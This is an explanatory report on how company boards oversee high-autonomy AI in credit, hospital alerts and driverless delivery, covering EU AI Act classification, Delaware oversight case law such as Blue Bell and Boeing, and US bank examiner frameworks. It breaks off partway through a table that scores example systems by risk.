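# Board oversight of high-autonomy AI in credit, health care and physical safety: independent validation, human override, audit trails and failure reporting

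## What these systems do and who is responsible for them

Companies and hospitals now let artificial intelligence (AI) make some decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as whether to grant a loan, which patient a nurse should check next, and when a van should brake. Critical-risk AI is a system of this kind that could seriously harm people or the company if it failed, and that acts with enough autonomy that the board of directors oversees it directly. This is a governance label that no statute defines, and a system can deserve it without falling into any legal category.

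Directors meet a few times a year to approve strategy and large risks, and to question the executives who run the company day to day. Board oversight of an AI system therefore means making sure that other people have put working controls on it and that problems are reported to the board, rather than reading the system's decisions. This oversight starts before the system goes live and continues for as long as it runs.

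### Three invented systems

The lender, the hospital and the delivery company below are all invented, though each resembles organisations that exist.

A consumer lender runs an AI agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions through software tools instead of producing a single prediction. The agent reads a loan application, fetches the applicant's credit file, checks payslips, gets a credit score from a separate model, approves or refuses the loan and sends the letter. It handles 10,000 applications a day, and no employee reviews its decisions before they go out. Wrongly refused applicants lose the loan, while wrongly approved ones take on debt they can't repay and the lender loses money. A fault affecting 1% of applications affects 100 people a day, or 3,000 over a monthly reporting period. The lender can reopen a wrongful refusal within days if it discovers the mistake, but it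 can't give back a flat the applicant lost in the meantime.

A hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The software estimates each patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and, above a set threshold, puts a warning on the nurse's screen. It only flags patients, and a doctor decides on treatment. A false alarm takes up a few minutes, may lead to a course of antibiotics the patient didn't need, and makes staff a little less patient with the next alarm. A missed case is far worse, because staff may take the lack of a warning as reassurance, and the patient loses hours of treatment that can't be recovered.

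A delivery company runs driverless vehicles on public streets. Software steers, brakes and picks the route, while an operator in a control room watches ten vehicles and can order any of them to stop. The people at risk are pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, none of whom chose to deal with the company. A collision may cause permanent injury, but it takes only a second or two, so the operator's stop command mostly helps with slower trouble, such as a vehicle blocking an ambulance.

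### From advice to unsupervised action

A system's autonomy is the extent to which its output takes effect without a person first approving it. This has little to do with how sophisticated the software is. A simple formula that automatically refuses loans has more autonomy than a sophisticated diagnostic model whose findings go to a doctor. Four levels of autonomy cover most cases.

| Step | What stands between output and effect | Example |
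| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | A person makes the decision and carries it out, using the output as one input | The sepsis alert |
| Approval (human-in-the-loop) | The system prepares an action; a person reviews and approves it before it takes effect | The lender's agent, if a loan officer signed off each decision |
| Supervised action (human-on-the-loop) | The system acts at once; a person monitors it and can intervene | The delivery vehicle |
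| Unsupervised action | The system acts at once; people see the results later, in samples, reports or complaints | The lender's agent as it actually runs |

A system's place on this scale depends on how an organization uses it, so it can change even when the model does not. If the hospital lets the alert order blood tests by itself, the alert moves from advice to unsupervised action for that task. Agents often have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. The lender could let its agent fetch credit files unsupervised but require approval for every refusal.

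Human oversight in practice can also differ from what is on paper. Suppose the lender hires ten reviewers to approve all 10,000 daily decisions. Each reviewer gets 1,000 applications, which leaves less than half a minute for each one in an eight-hour day. Spending five minutes on each would take more than 100 reviewers. With only ten, the system is nominally human-in-the-loop but probably closer to unsupervised, even though a person signs off on every decision.

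### Who does what

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The code is for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large models underneath chatbots and agents. It does not bind a lender or a hospital as such, but the same division of responsibilities suits them well enough.

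At the lender, the board oversees the agent by approving its use, setting limits on it and questioning management. Company law gives directors duties of their own here. Management owns the agent, and the executive who runs consumer lending is responsible for its failures as well as its profits. The builders, the engineers who design, configure and update the agent, usually work for that executive. They know the agent best but are poor judges of it, because they have already tested for the failures they thought of.

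Risk staff, including validators, handle support and monitoring. Validators could arguably be classified differently, but it matters more that they did not build the system, do not gain from its approval, and can require changes. Internal audit provides assurance, usually without re-testing the model. Auditors check whether the validators tested it, whether management fixed the problems they found, and whether the controls described in the policy exist. The European Commission notes that the code also requires companies to give the people in these roles staff, money, information and computing power. Validators can do little without access to the model.

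Responsibility is also divided between organisations. The provider develops or supplies an AI system and the deployer uses it. The hospital, which bought its alert, is a deployer. The lender may well be both, because under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, a company that adapts a bought-in system for a high-risk use becomes its provider. An amendment in July 2026 specified that the original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A lender that builds its agent on such a product takes on a provider's duties but has no right under this provision to the supplier's documents, so someone should read the supplier's terms before the engineers start work.

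Each sector has its own outside regulators: financial supervisors for the lender, medical device authorities for the alert, and vehicle approval authorities for the delivery company. The 2026 amendment gave the EU's central AI Office more power over some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. National supervisors still keep the lead for financial institutions, according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley.

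### Four controls that depend on one another

Independent validation means that competent people who did not build the system, and do not gain from its approval, test it and can require changes. Human override lets a person reject, change or reverse one output, or stop the whole system. An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, which data and version it used, and who approved or changed the result. Failure reporting means reporting a problem within a set time to someone with authority to act and, where the law requires it, to a regulator.

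Each of the four controls is of little use without the others. Suppose an update makes the lender's agent read weekly pay as monthly pay, so it understates some applicants' incomes by a factor of about four and refuses them. Over a week, customers complain and loan officers reverse 40 refusals. If the override screen doesn't store the reasons, nobody can see that the 40 cases share a cause. If it stores them but nobody reads the records, nobody reports the problem and the agent keeps refusing people. If the validators never established how many reversals are normal, 40 in 70,000 decisions look like random variation.

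Failure reports should also lead to further validation. Once the payslip fault is reported, the validators should re-examine the agent, since they evidently approved it, or the update, without testing for weekly pay.

### Law, guidance and standards

A company that breaks binding law can face fines, orders or lawsuits. The EU AI Act is binding law, and the 2026 amendment is also "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States."

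Supervisory guidance explains how an authority interprets the law or what its inspectors expect to find. In May 2026, the European Commission published such guidance on which systems count as high-risk, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission states in its general principles for the guidelines that they "are not binding" and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A company may depart from guidance but should expect to explain why.

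Guidance can also leave out the systems a board wants help with. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which regulates US national banks, replaced its long-standing guidance on model risk management, the banking practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models used to make decisions. It also withdrew an older text on credit scoring models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the new guidance, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve, excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. An American version of the lender's agent would therefore fall outside the guidance, though US lending law would still apply to every refusal.

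Standards bodies write voluntary standards, which companies can normally ignore, but following them can bring legal advantages in the EU. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For some products, EU law also lets the manufacturer skip an outside assessor if it has applied such standards. Under the amended Act, the manufacturer of a high-risk product can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, covering all the Act's technical requirements. Voluntary codes of practice have less legal force. The European Union notes in the amendment that the codes for general-purpose models have limited legal effect and carry no presumption of conformity.

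### The EU AI Act's high-risk category

In the Act, "high-risk system" is a legal category that carries duties including human oversight, logging and incident reporting. A system can qualify by serving one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring or sorting emergency calls. It can also qualify if it is a product, or a safety component of one, regulated under the product laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require a third party to assess the product.

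The lender's agent falls under Annex III, which covers evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score. The European Commission's draft interpretation excludes systems that score only companies, systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, and software that only sets prices. It includes systems that assess creditworthiness and set the price in one process. The draft also excludes leisure and travel loans as non-essential, but a system meant for both essential and non-essential lending counts as high-risk.

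On this reading, splitting the agent into modules would not avoid the high-risk classification, because the Commission would assess linked components, including agentic ones, as a whole when together they serve a high-risk purpose. Adding a human reviewer would not avoid it either, because classification depends on what the system is for. The Act exempts narrow procedural and preparatory tasks, but not in systems that profile people, and scoring a person's finances is almost certainly profiling. The legal category therefore does not depend on the autonomy scale, and the lender's agent would be high-risk at any step of that scale.

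The sepsis alert is most likely covered as a medical device. A lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, from the regulatory affairs society RAPS, explains that an AI device is high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must approve it. That means roughly Class IIa and above under the EU's device rules, which generally includes software that informs diagnosis or treatment. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that the threshold may shift if the EU adopts proposed changes to how it classifies medical software. Emergency triage software that is not a medical device falls under Annex III instead, which has an earlier deadline.

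The duties on the alert may also shrink. The amendment allows the Commission to limit specific requirements where device law already protects people equally well, and obliges it to specify those limits by 2 August 2027. (The law firm summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2028; the official text has the earlier date.)

The delivery vehicle is high-risk under the Act, but the Act's main high-risk duties do not apply to it directly. The European Commission uses lane assistance as an example of a safety component, because a system that steers unexpectedly can cause a collision, and software that does all the driving is a clearer case. The duties do not apply directly because vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I. They are to come later, through the vehicle rules themselves. Calling the vehicle a machine would not change much, since the 2026 amendment moved machinery into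 Section B as well.

Under Article 113 of the Act, as the European Union amended it, high-risk duties apply to Annex III systems, including the lender's agent, from 2 December 2027, and to Annex I systems, including the sepsis alert as a medical device, from 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Lawmakers said they postponed them because technical standards and guidance were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

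Systems already in service get further relief. If the first unit of a type and model was lawfully on the EU market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to that type and model only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may include the alert if the hospital is public. An agent whose provider updates it every few weeks will probably undergo a significant design change long before hospital software does. But in 2029 a lender could still be running an agent that refuses thousands of people a day and is subject to none of the Act's high-risk duties, provided it went live in time and its design has not changed significantly. Data protection and consumer credit law would still apply.

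## What directors can be held to

The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers but does not specifically assign any to company directors. If a lender's AI agent breaks the Act, the lender pays the fine. Directors' personal duties come from company law and from sector rules for banks, insurers and hospitals, and on the whole they are less demanding than governance advice suggests.

The fullest case law comes from Delaware, where most large American public companies are incorporated. Delaware judges have read the minutes of several boards after a disaster and explained what they expected to find in them, so their opinions are useful even to organizations they don't bind, such as a German lender or a British hospital.

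### The Delaware duty, step by step

In 1996 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, reviewed the settlement of a suit against the directors of Caremark, a health care company in trouble over payments to doctors. The court concluded that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a reasonable system for bringing problems to their attention. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule in Stone v. Ritter in 2006, and lawyers call suits under it Caremark claims.

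Directors can breach their duty of oversight by setting up no reporting system or controls, or by setting them up and then consciously failing to monitor them. The second usually means that directors received a serious warning and did nothing. Strine (2019), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, said that a board must at least "try" to meet this duty.

A shareholder faces several obstacles to winning a judgment against directors. The money lost is the company's, so the shareholder sues on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company. People the AI system harmed, such as an applicant who lost a flat or a cyclist in hospital, get nothing from the suit. The board normally decides whether the company sues anyone, so the shareholder must either ask the directors to sue themselves or show that asking would be futile because too many of them face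 a real prospect of liability. Showing futility requires specific facts, which usually come from minutes and board papers that Delaware law lets shareholders inspect before they file.

The shareholder must also show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Delaware lets companies excuse directors in advance from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty, and its courts treat a bad-faith failure of oversight as disloyalty. So a director who was merely careless will usually not have to pay damages.

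Stone v. Ritter is typical. A bank had paid $50 million in fines for its employees' failure to comply with the federal Bank Secrecy Act, but the directors won because they had a compliance system in place, even though it failed. The board had put considerable resources into compliance, delegated the work to named employees and departments, and relied on their periodic reports. The judge in Caremark had already called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff, and later judges have often repeated the phrase.

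### Blue Bell and the 737 MAX

Marchand v. Barnhill concerned Blue Bell, an American ice cream maker whose products made eight people ill with listeria in 2015. Three of them died. The company recalled everything it sold and laid off more than a third of its workforce.

The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to this report's subject because software was central to it. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The program relied on a single sensor, acted without a pilot's approval, and was not properly described in the pilots' manuals. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. MCAS was not AI in today's sense, but it was a poorly supervised automated system, since many of the pilots supervising it didn't know it was there.

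In both cases the judges let the shareholders' claims against the directors go ahead. Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, remarked on how similar the facts were to Blue Bell's. When deciding whether to let claims proceed, a court takes the shareholders' account as true, so the gaps below are allegations drawn from company records. Neither case went to trial.

| | Blue Bell | Boeing, before April 2019 |
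| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee | None covered food safety | Five standing committees, none with aircraft safety in its charter |
| Regular time on the agenda | None for food safety | None for aircraft safety |
| Duty on management to report | None; managers discussed operations as they chose | None; the chief executive's monthly notes covered sales, deliveries and finances |
| News that stayed with management | Positive listeria tests, five in 2013 and ten in 2014 | Employees' safety complaints; after the first crash, a risk analysis that found an unacceptable chance of another |
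| What the board heard | An outside sanitation audit "went well" | The fleet was safe |
| First response to the harm | Left to management, with a resolution of support | An optional call 25 days after the first crash, with no minutes |

Blue Bell's directors defended themselves as the board of any regulated company might, by pointing to the firm's safety manuals, commissioned audits and government inspections. The lower court had accepted these as a monitoring system. Strine disagreed because they showed only that management was following routine rules, and none of them required anyone to report to the board. A lender could make the same mistake by citing its AI agent's technical documentation as evidence of board oversight.

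At Boeing, engineers' concerns went to an internal safety review body that had no link to the board. After the first crash, the aviation regulator estimated that MCAS would cause a fatal accident every two to three years without a software fix, and Boeing reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. Management did not brief the board on these findings. In February 2019 the directors formally decided to delay any investigation, and the second aircraft crashed two weeks later.

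Proving what directors knew is normally the hard part, but Boeing's directors had supplied the evidence themselves. Five days after the second crash, one director wrote to another recalling that at Medtronic, where both had been directors, board meetings opened with product quality and safety, before financial results. The recipient also told the press, falsely, that Boeing's board met very quickly after the first crash to consider grounding the aircraft. Zurn concluded that the directors knew what a board should have been doing.

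Gaps in the paperwork also count against directors. Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021) highlights the court's inference that helpful information missing from the documents did not exist. If a board carefully discusses the lender's AI agent but does not minute the discussion, a court may infer that it never took place.

### Boeing again, with a reporting system

The court approved a settlement of the 737 MAX suit in 2022. It provided for a board committee on aerospace safety, at least three directors with knowledge of aviation, engineering or product safety, and a payment of $237.5 million to the company. Shareholders sued again after a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet in January 2024. Factory workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back.

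This time the court dismissed the shareholders' claims, on 13 August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The board had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Reports on significant incidents were meant to reach the committee or the board within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable. The committee met within a day of the blowout.

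Under the court's standard, a red flag must signal that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, be clear enough that ignoring it implies conscious neglect, and closely match what later went wrong. Even gross negligence is not enough. The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings from board papers and called nearly all of them red flags, but most of those pages described general manufacturing risks or problems that management was already working on.

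Boeing's board learned that employees were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and in 2023 it learned that two years of corrective work had brought no meaningful improvement. The court saw no red flag because management had a plan each time. Similarly, the lender's board could read every month that loan officers were reversing more of the agent's refusals, approve a new remedial plan each time, and be fairly safe from a Caremark claim, even if applicants were no better off.

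The ruling also separates business risk from legal risk. Directors have wide discretion over how much business risk to accept, but none to break the law. The court cited an earlier observation that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability for business risk alone. If the lender's agent approves too many loans that customers can't repay, the losses are probably business risk. Refusing people on grounds that lending law forbids is legal risk, and a board that knowingly lets this continue because the agent is profitable is the most exposed to liability. Where few binding rules apply to a new technology, shareholders have fewer legal breaches on which to base a claim, so the delays and exemptions in the EU Act may indirectly weaken this pressure on directors.

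*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), from the law firm Debevoise, recommends that boards assign responsibility for critical risks, maintain working channels for escalation, and record at the time how they dealt with what they were told. *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, gives similar advice. They represented Boeing, so their account of how widely the decision applies may not be neutral.

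Some oversight claims still survive motions to dismiss. In September 2025 a Delaware court refused to dismiss claims over a drug company's compliance with federal rules, according to Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026). Directors and officers of eXp World Holdings also failed to win dismissal of claims that they had ignored warnings of sexual misconduct, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026). An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first Caremark claim involving a public company director to reach trial, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

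Directors also face claims other than those over oversight. A separate federal suit over what Boeing disclosed about the door plug was still pending after the August ruling, according to *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

### No ruling on AI yet

No Delaware court had decided a Caremark claim about AI risk by mid-May 2026 (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026, *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*). Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported still no final decision in June, and none appears to have followed. The closest decision is the 2024 dismissal of a shareholder's claim that a telecommunications company failed to stop its parent from pooling customer data to train AI. The shareholder had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile, according to Law360's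 *Delaware Vice Chancellor Shareholder Does Not Show Presuit Demand Was Futile* (2024).

Shareholders have filed new complaints, mostly about training data. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) describes an April complaint against 14 current and former Adobe directors and officers, filed after writers and others accused the company of copyright infringement. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* covers a similar complaint from August, and its *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* covers a November suit over copyright and biometric data. All three suits are in federal courts in California, and their claims are allegations. None concerns a system that wrongly refused a loan, missed a sick patient or hit someone.

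Advice to a lender's directors about what Delaware law requires for an AI agent extrapolates from cases about the safety of ice cream and aircraft. That is reasonable for a company whose main business runs through the agent, but weaker for a manufacturer that uses AI to sort job applications, because a court may not see that use as central to the company.

### Rules that name the board or a senior person

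European financial regulation is much more explicit about directors' duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers and many other financial firms. It deals with risk from information technology in general, including AI agents. Article 5 requires the management body, roughly the board, to define, approve and oversee the firm's arrangements for managing this risk, and gives it ultimate responsibility. Board members must keep their knowledge up to date through regular training, and the board must set up channels that inform it of major incidents. Member States must let authorities penalise individual board members for breaches, subject to national law. A consumer lender with no banking or payments licence may fall outside DORA, so it should check whether the act applies.

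The United Kingdom instead holds named people responsible. Under its senior managers regime, each senior manager of a financial firm has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban that manager, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps. That standard is closer to negligence than to bad faith, so enforcement is a far more realistic threat than a Caremark claim. The regime mostly affects executives and the chairs of the board and its main committees, because most ordinary outside directors are not senior managers.

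British banks that use their own models to calculate capital also have supervisory guidance on model risk (SS1/23). Under this guidance, the board should approve the framework for managing models and set the bank's appetite for model risk, and a senior manager should be accountable for the framework. Maheshwari (2026) notes in *From Black Boxes to Boardrooms* that the guidance expressly covers machine learning.

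American insurance rules require less of the board. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that about half the states have since issued. Under it, insurers should have a written AI programme run by senior managers, who answer to the board or one of its committees. The bulletin is guidance, though it is based on binding state laws against unfair practices.

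Federal rules require any US hospital that treats patients under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to have a governing body that is legally responsible for how the hospital is run. That body is also responsible for the hospital's programme to improve quality and safety. The rules do not mention AI, but the sepsis alert affects patient safety. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance asking hospitals to keep their boards informed about AI tools and any harm they cause. Many hospitals are non-profits with no shareholders, so enforcement against their directors depends largely on state attorneys general.

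### The board disappears from American model guidance

US bank supervisors have moved in the opposite direction. Their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, explicitly held the board ultimately responsible but expected it to delegate the running of the framework to senior management. The board or its delegates were to approve model risk policies and review them every year, and senior management was to report significant model risk to the board.

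The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced SR 11-7 in April, assigns no duties to the board of directors. Its section on roles recommends only clear accountability and named individuals at each stage of a model's life. The agencies said a bank would not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. In advice published in February, Maheshwari had told bank boards that examiners were applying SR 11-7 to machine learning models.

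A bank examiner can therefore no longer cite a line of model guidance to a board that never discusses its models. Directors still have their Delaware duty, however, which never depended on SR 11-7. Strine's reasoning about Blue Bell applies here too, since satisfying a regulator does not amount to having a board-level system. A bank that cancels its annual model report because supervisors stopped asking for it would also lose the kind of record that protected the directors in Stone v. Ritter and in the second Boeing case.

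### What a board can hand over

Much advice goes further than any of these rules. A consultancy's guest article published by UK Finance, the British banking trade body, recommends making AI risk a standing item on board agendas. Maheshwari wants boards to approve a risk appetite for AI, set limits on automated decisions and review each important deployment. Delaware law does not require these steps, though they may be good ideas, and Zurn stressed in 2021 that even the gaps found at Blue Bell were not a checklist.

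Directors can delegate nearly all of the work. Engineers can monitor the agent, validators can test it, and a committee can read the reports. Strine noted that directors usually win when they can point to a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol, or outside monitors and auditors. Under Delaware law, a board could even let management approve individual AI systems. Similarly, in 2011 Boeing's board gave the chief executive authority over the 737 MAX's final specifications without returning for approval. The court did not treat the delegation in itself as a breach, but it objected that nothing required him to report on safety.

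Directors have to decide for themselves what must reach the board. If managers choose when to report on a critical risk, the board has no system for overseeing it, even if they report often. Directors also have to decide for themselves how to respond to a clear warning. They can ask a committee or an outside investigator to find the facts, but Boeing's directors accepted the chief executive's assurances while newspapers were reporting the opposite. Under DORA, the board must also perform certain formal acts itself, including approving the technology risk framework, and directors must take the required training themselves.

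Delegating oversight to a committee can also fail unnoticed. After the second crash, Boeing's board set up a committee to examine aircraft safety, which held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts. One director was the only board member present at more than half of them.

"Direct" oversight of critical-risk AI should therefore be modest in scope. At the lender, the board would name a committee for the agent, set a schedule for reports on it, and require management to report certain events even if management considers them unimportant. The board would also let the head of validation contact the committee's chair without going through the executive who profits from the agent.

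### Whether directors know enough

The usual objection is that boards cannot oversee what they do not understand. Maheshwari observes that few bank directors could challenge how a model was trained, whether its inputs introduce bias, or how it would behave in a recession. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *How Boards Can Shrink The AI Governance Gap* believe that most companies lack the structures to oversee AI and that their directors do not know enough about it. If they are right, a board might approve the agent after a presentation it could not judge, and its approval would mainly make the project look respectable.

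Ignorance is a limited legal defence for directors. The court in Caremark accepted that they can't have detailed information about everything a company does, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts. But directors must still arrange to be told about problems. Only the EU rule, which requires training, makes technical knowledge itself a duty.

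The 737 MAX record also suggests that boards fail on simpler things first. Three people who attended the 2011 meeting at which directors approved the aircraft recalled that nobody asked whether larger engines would affect its safety. A director does not need an engineering degree to ask that. The lender's directors could likewise ask, without training in statistics, who tested the agent, what the testers found that worried them, and how quickly someone could switch it off. They could also notice when the answers come only from the people who built the agent.

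Still, the objection has some force, because a non-specialist may not recognise an evasive answer, and management gave both failed boards favourable summaries. Recruiting specialists helps only partly. By the time of the door plug accident, Boeing's safety committee was made up of independent directors with extensive backgrounds in engineering, manufacturing, aviation or safety. They could question management about quality in the factory, but they still depended on someone there to record that four bolts had been removed.

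## Deciding which systems need the board's direct attention

A large lender or hospital may run hundreds of AI systems, but its directors can follow only a few closely. A committee that sets aside four hours a year for AI, and wants to spend half an hour on each critical system twice a year, can cover only four systems. The board should set the method for choosing them itself, because otherwise managers decide what the directors see.

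Under this procedure, the company lists every AI system it uses, scores each one, sends those above a set threshold to the board for approval, records what each approved system may do, and rescores a system after any material change. Delaware law would let management approve every system, so a board that sets such a threshold usually does so by choice.

### Listing every system

American state examiners may begin by asking a bank where it uses AI, according to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* (2026). Few companies will find that easy to answer, because much of their AI comes inside products they bought for other reasons. In a newsletter for bankers, Meghji warns that fraud software, call centres, loan pricing tools and marketing platforms all run models that banks have never listed. A hospital's sepsis alert may have arrived as a feature of its patient record software. Suppliers can also add AI in a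 routine update, with no new purchase for anyone to notice.

General-purpose chatbots cause a different difficulty because one product can have many uses. FTI Consulting's *Banking’s AI Rulebook* gives the hypothetical example of a bank with a customer help chatbot and a ChatGPT subscription for all staff. The help chatbot has an owner and one job, but staff might be using ChatGPT to summarise loan applications, support compliance reports or draft letters to clients, and the bank may have no record of which. The list should therefore have one line for each use, because an entry such as "ChatGPT, all staff" is too vague to score.

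Each line of the list should name the system's owner, the supplier or team that provided it, its level of autonomy, and what the company would do without it. It should also name the systems that feed it and the ones it feeds, because these links show how far a fault could spread. The lender's agent, for example, relies on a separate credit score model, so a fault in that model would affect the agent's decisions. American Banker cites a finding by Galileo that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours, though Galileo sells AI monitoring tools and its figure may not apply to a lender.

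A column for high-risk status under the EU AI Act is also useful, but it can't replace the score because that status doesn't depend on autonomy.

### The OCC's framework

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a supervisory framework issued on 4 November, offers the most detailed official help with scoring. Super intelligence (SI) is the term US federal agencies have used since autumn 2026 for what they used to call AI. It does not imply superhuman ability, and the OCC applies it even to a simple program that follows fixed rules.

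The framework covers ordinary banking uses such as credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It partly fills the gap left by the April guidance on model risk, since the OCC describes the framework as more applicable to generative and agentic systems. It has sixteen components grouped under six pillars, and two components appear under two pillars.

| Pillar | Components | What it would cover at the lender |
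| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which loans the agent may decide |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to applicants if it is wrong |
| Control | Human approval and monitoring; cybersecurity; compliance; privacy; data governance; model risk management | What prevents an unlawful refusal or a forged payslip from getting through |
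| Oversight | Governance and accountability; human approval and monitoring; performance monitoring; reporting and transparency | Who watches the agent and who answers for it |
| Resilience | Operational resilience; cybersecurity | How the lender would process 10,000 applications a day without it |
| Assurance | Testing; documentation and auditability; third-party and vendor risk; internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the controls still work |

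The second component matters most for sorting. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has handed over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists more detailed factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can explain the output, how broad the system's permissions are, and which other systems depend on it. The OCC also defines risk tiers and provides a method for sorting uses into them, but labels both as illustrative.

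The framework does not bind banks. It is for examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Its wording is cautious throughout, describing what banks "may" do and how controls "could" increase. Even so, Schroeder (2026) writes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank's risk staff will probably treat it as advance notice of examiners' questions.

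The OCC also does not require a separate risk appetite for SI (a board-approved statement of how much of that risk the bank will accept), and it tells examiners not to treat SI as a separate risk category. Bad loans that an agent approves are credit risk, and unlawful refusals are compliance risk. This makes sense because a customer who can't repay costs the bank the same whoever approved the loan. But a bank could stay within each of its existing limits while one agent, or one supplier, contributes to the risk under all of them. The OCC says it is not implying that banks must add SI risks together, but a board that wants the combined picture can still ask for it. Morrison Foerster includes an SI risk appetite among the things a board and senior management may choose to set.

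### What state examiners use

Many American consumer lenders are not national banks, so the OCC does not examine them. For them, the more relevant document is the framework released on 16 September 2026 by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' umbrella group. The group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource to help state examiners assess AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial companies. An American version of the invented lender could easily be a state-licensed nonbank.

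State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026), but the OCC supervises many of the largest. The state playbook gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers to apply. Like the OCC's framework, it covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

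The two frameworks differ more in how supervisors present them than in what they cover. The OCC says it is setting no expectations. By mid-November the states were making AI part of routine examinations, and PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) says this gives lenders more concrete expectations for documenting AI use, managing its risks and protecting consumers. A lender that can't produce a list of its systems is therefore likely to have trouble early in a state examination, whatever the playbook's legal status. Both frameworks sort uses by risk, so one well-kept list should work for both.

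### Scoring five systems

The scale below is an invented example that uses the OCC's three considerations. A system gets one to three points for each, and more points mean more risk.

| Points | Consequence of failure | Transfer of agency | Human oversight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Minor and soon put right | Informs or drafts | A person properly checks each output first |
| 2 | Serious for a few people, or a loss the company can absorb | Prepares an action, or takes minor ones | A person can usually step in before harm occurs |
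| 3 | Death, lasting injury, serious harm to many people, or a loss that endangers the company | Commits the company or moves physical objects | Nobody is likely to step in in time |

This section adds two systems to the examples of the lender, the hospital and the delivery company. One is a payment agent that follows a few fixed rules and can pay up to €5,000 without human approval when a supplier's invoice matches an order. The other is a drafting assistant that helps staff write internal memos and is built on one of the most advanced language models available.

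| System and failure | Consequence | Agency | Oversight | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender's agent wrongly refuses applicants | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Delivery vehicle hits a cyclist | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Payment agent pays a fraudster | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Sepsis alert misses a case | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
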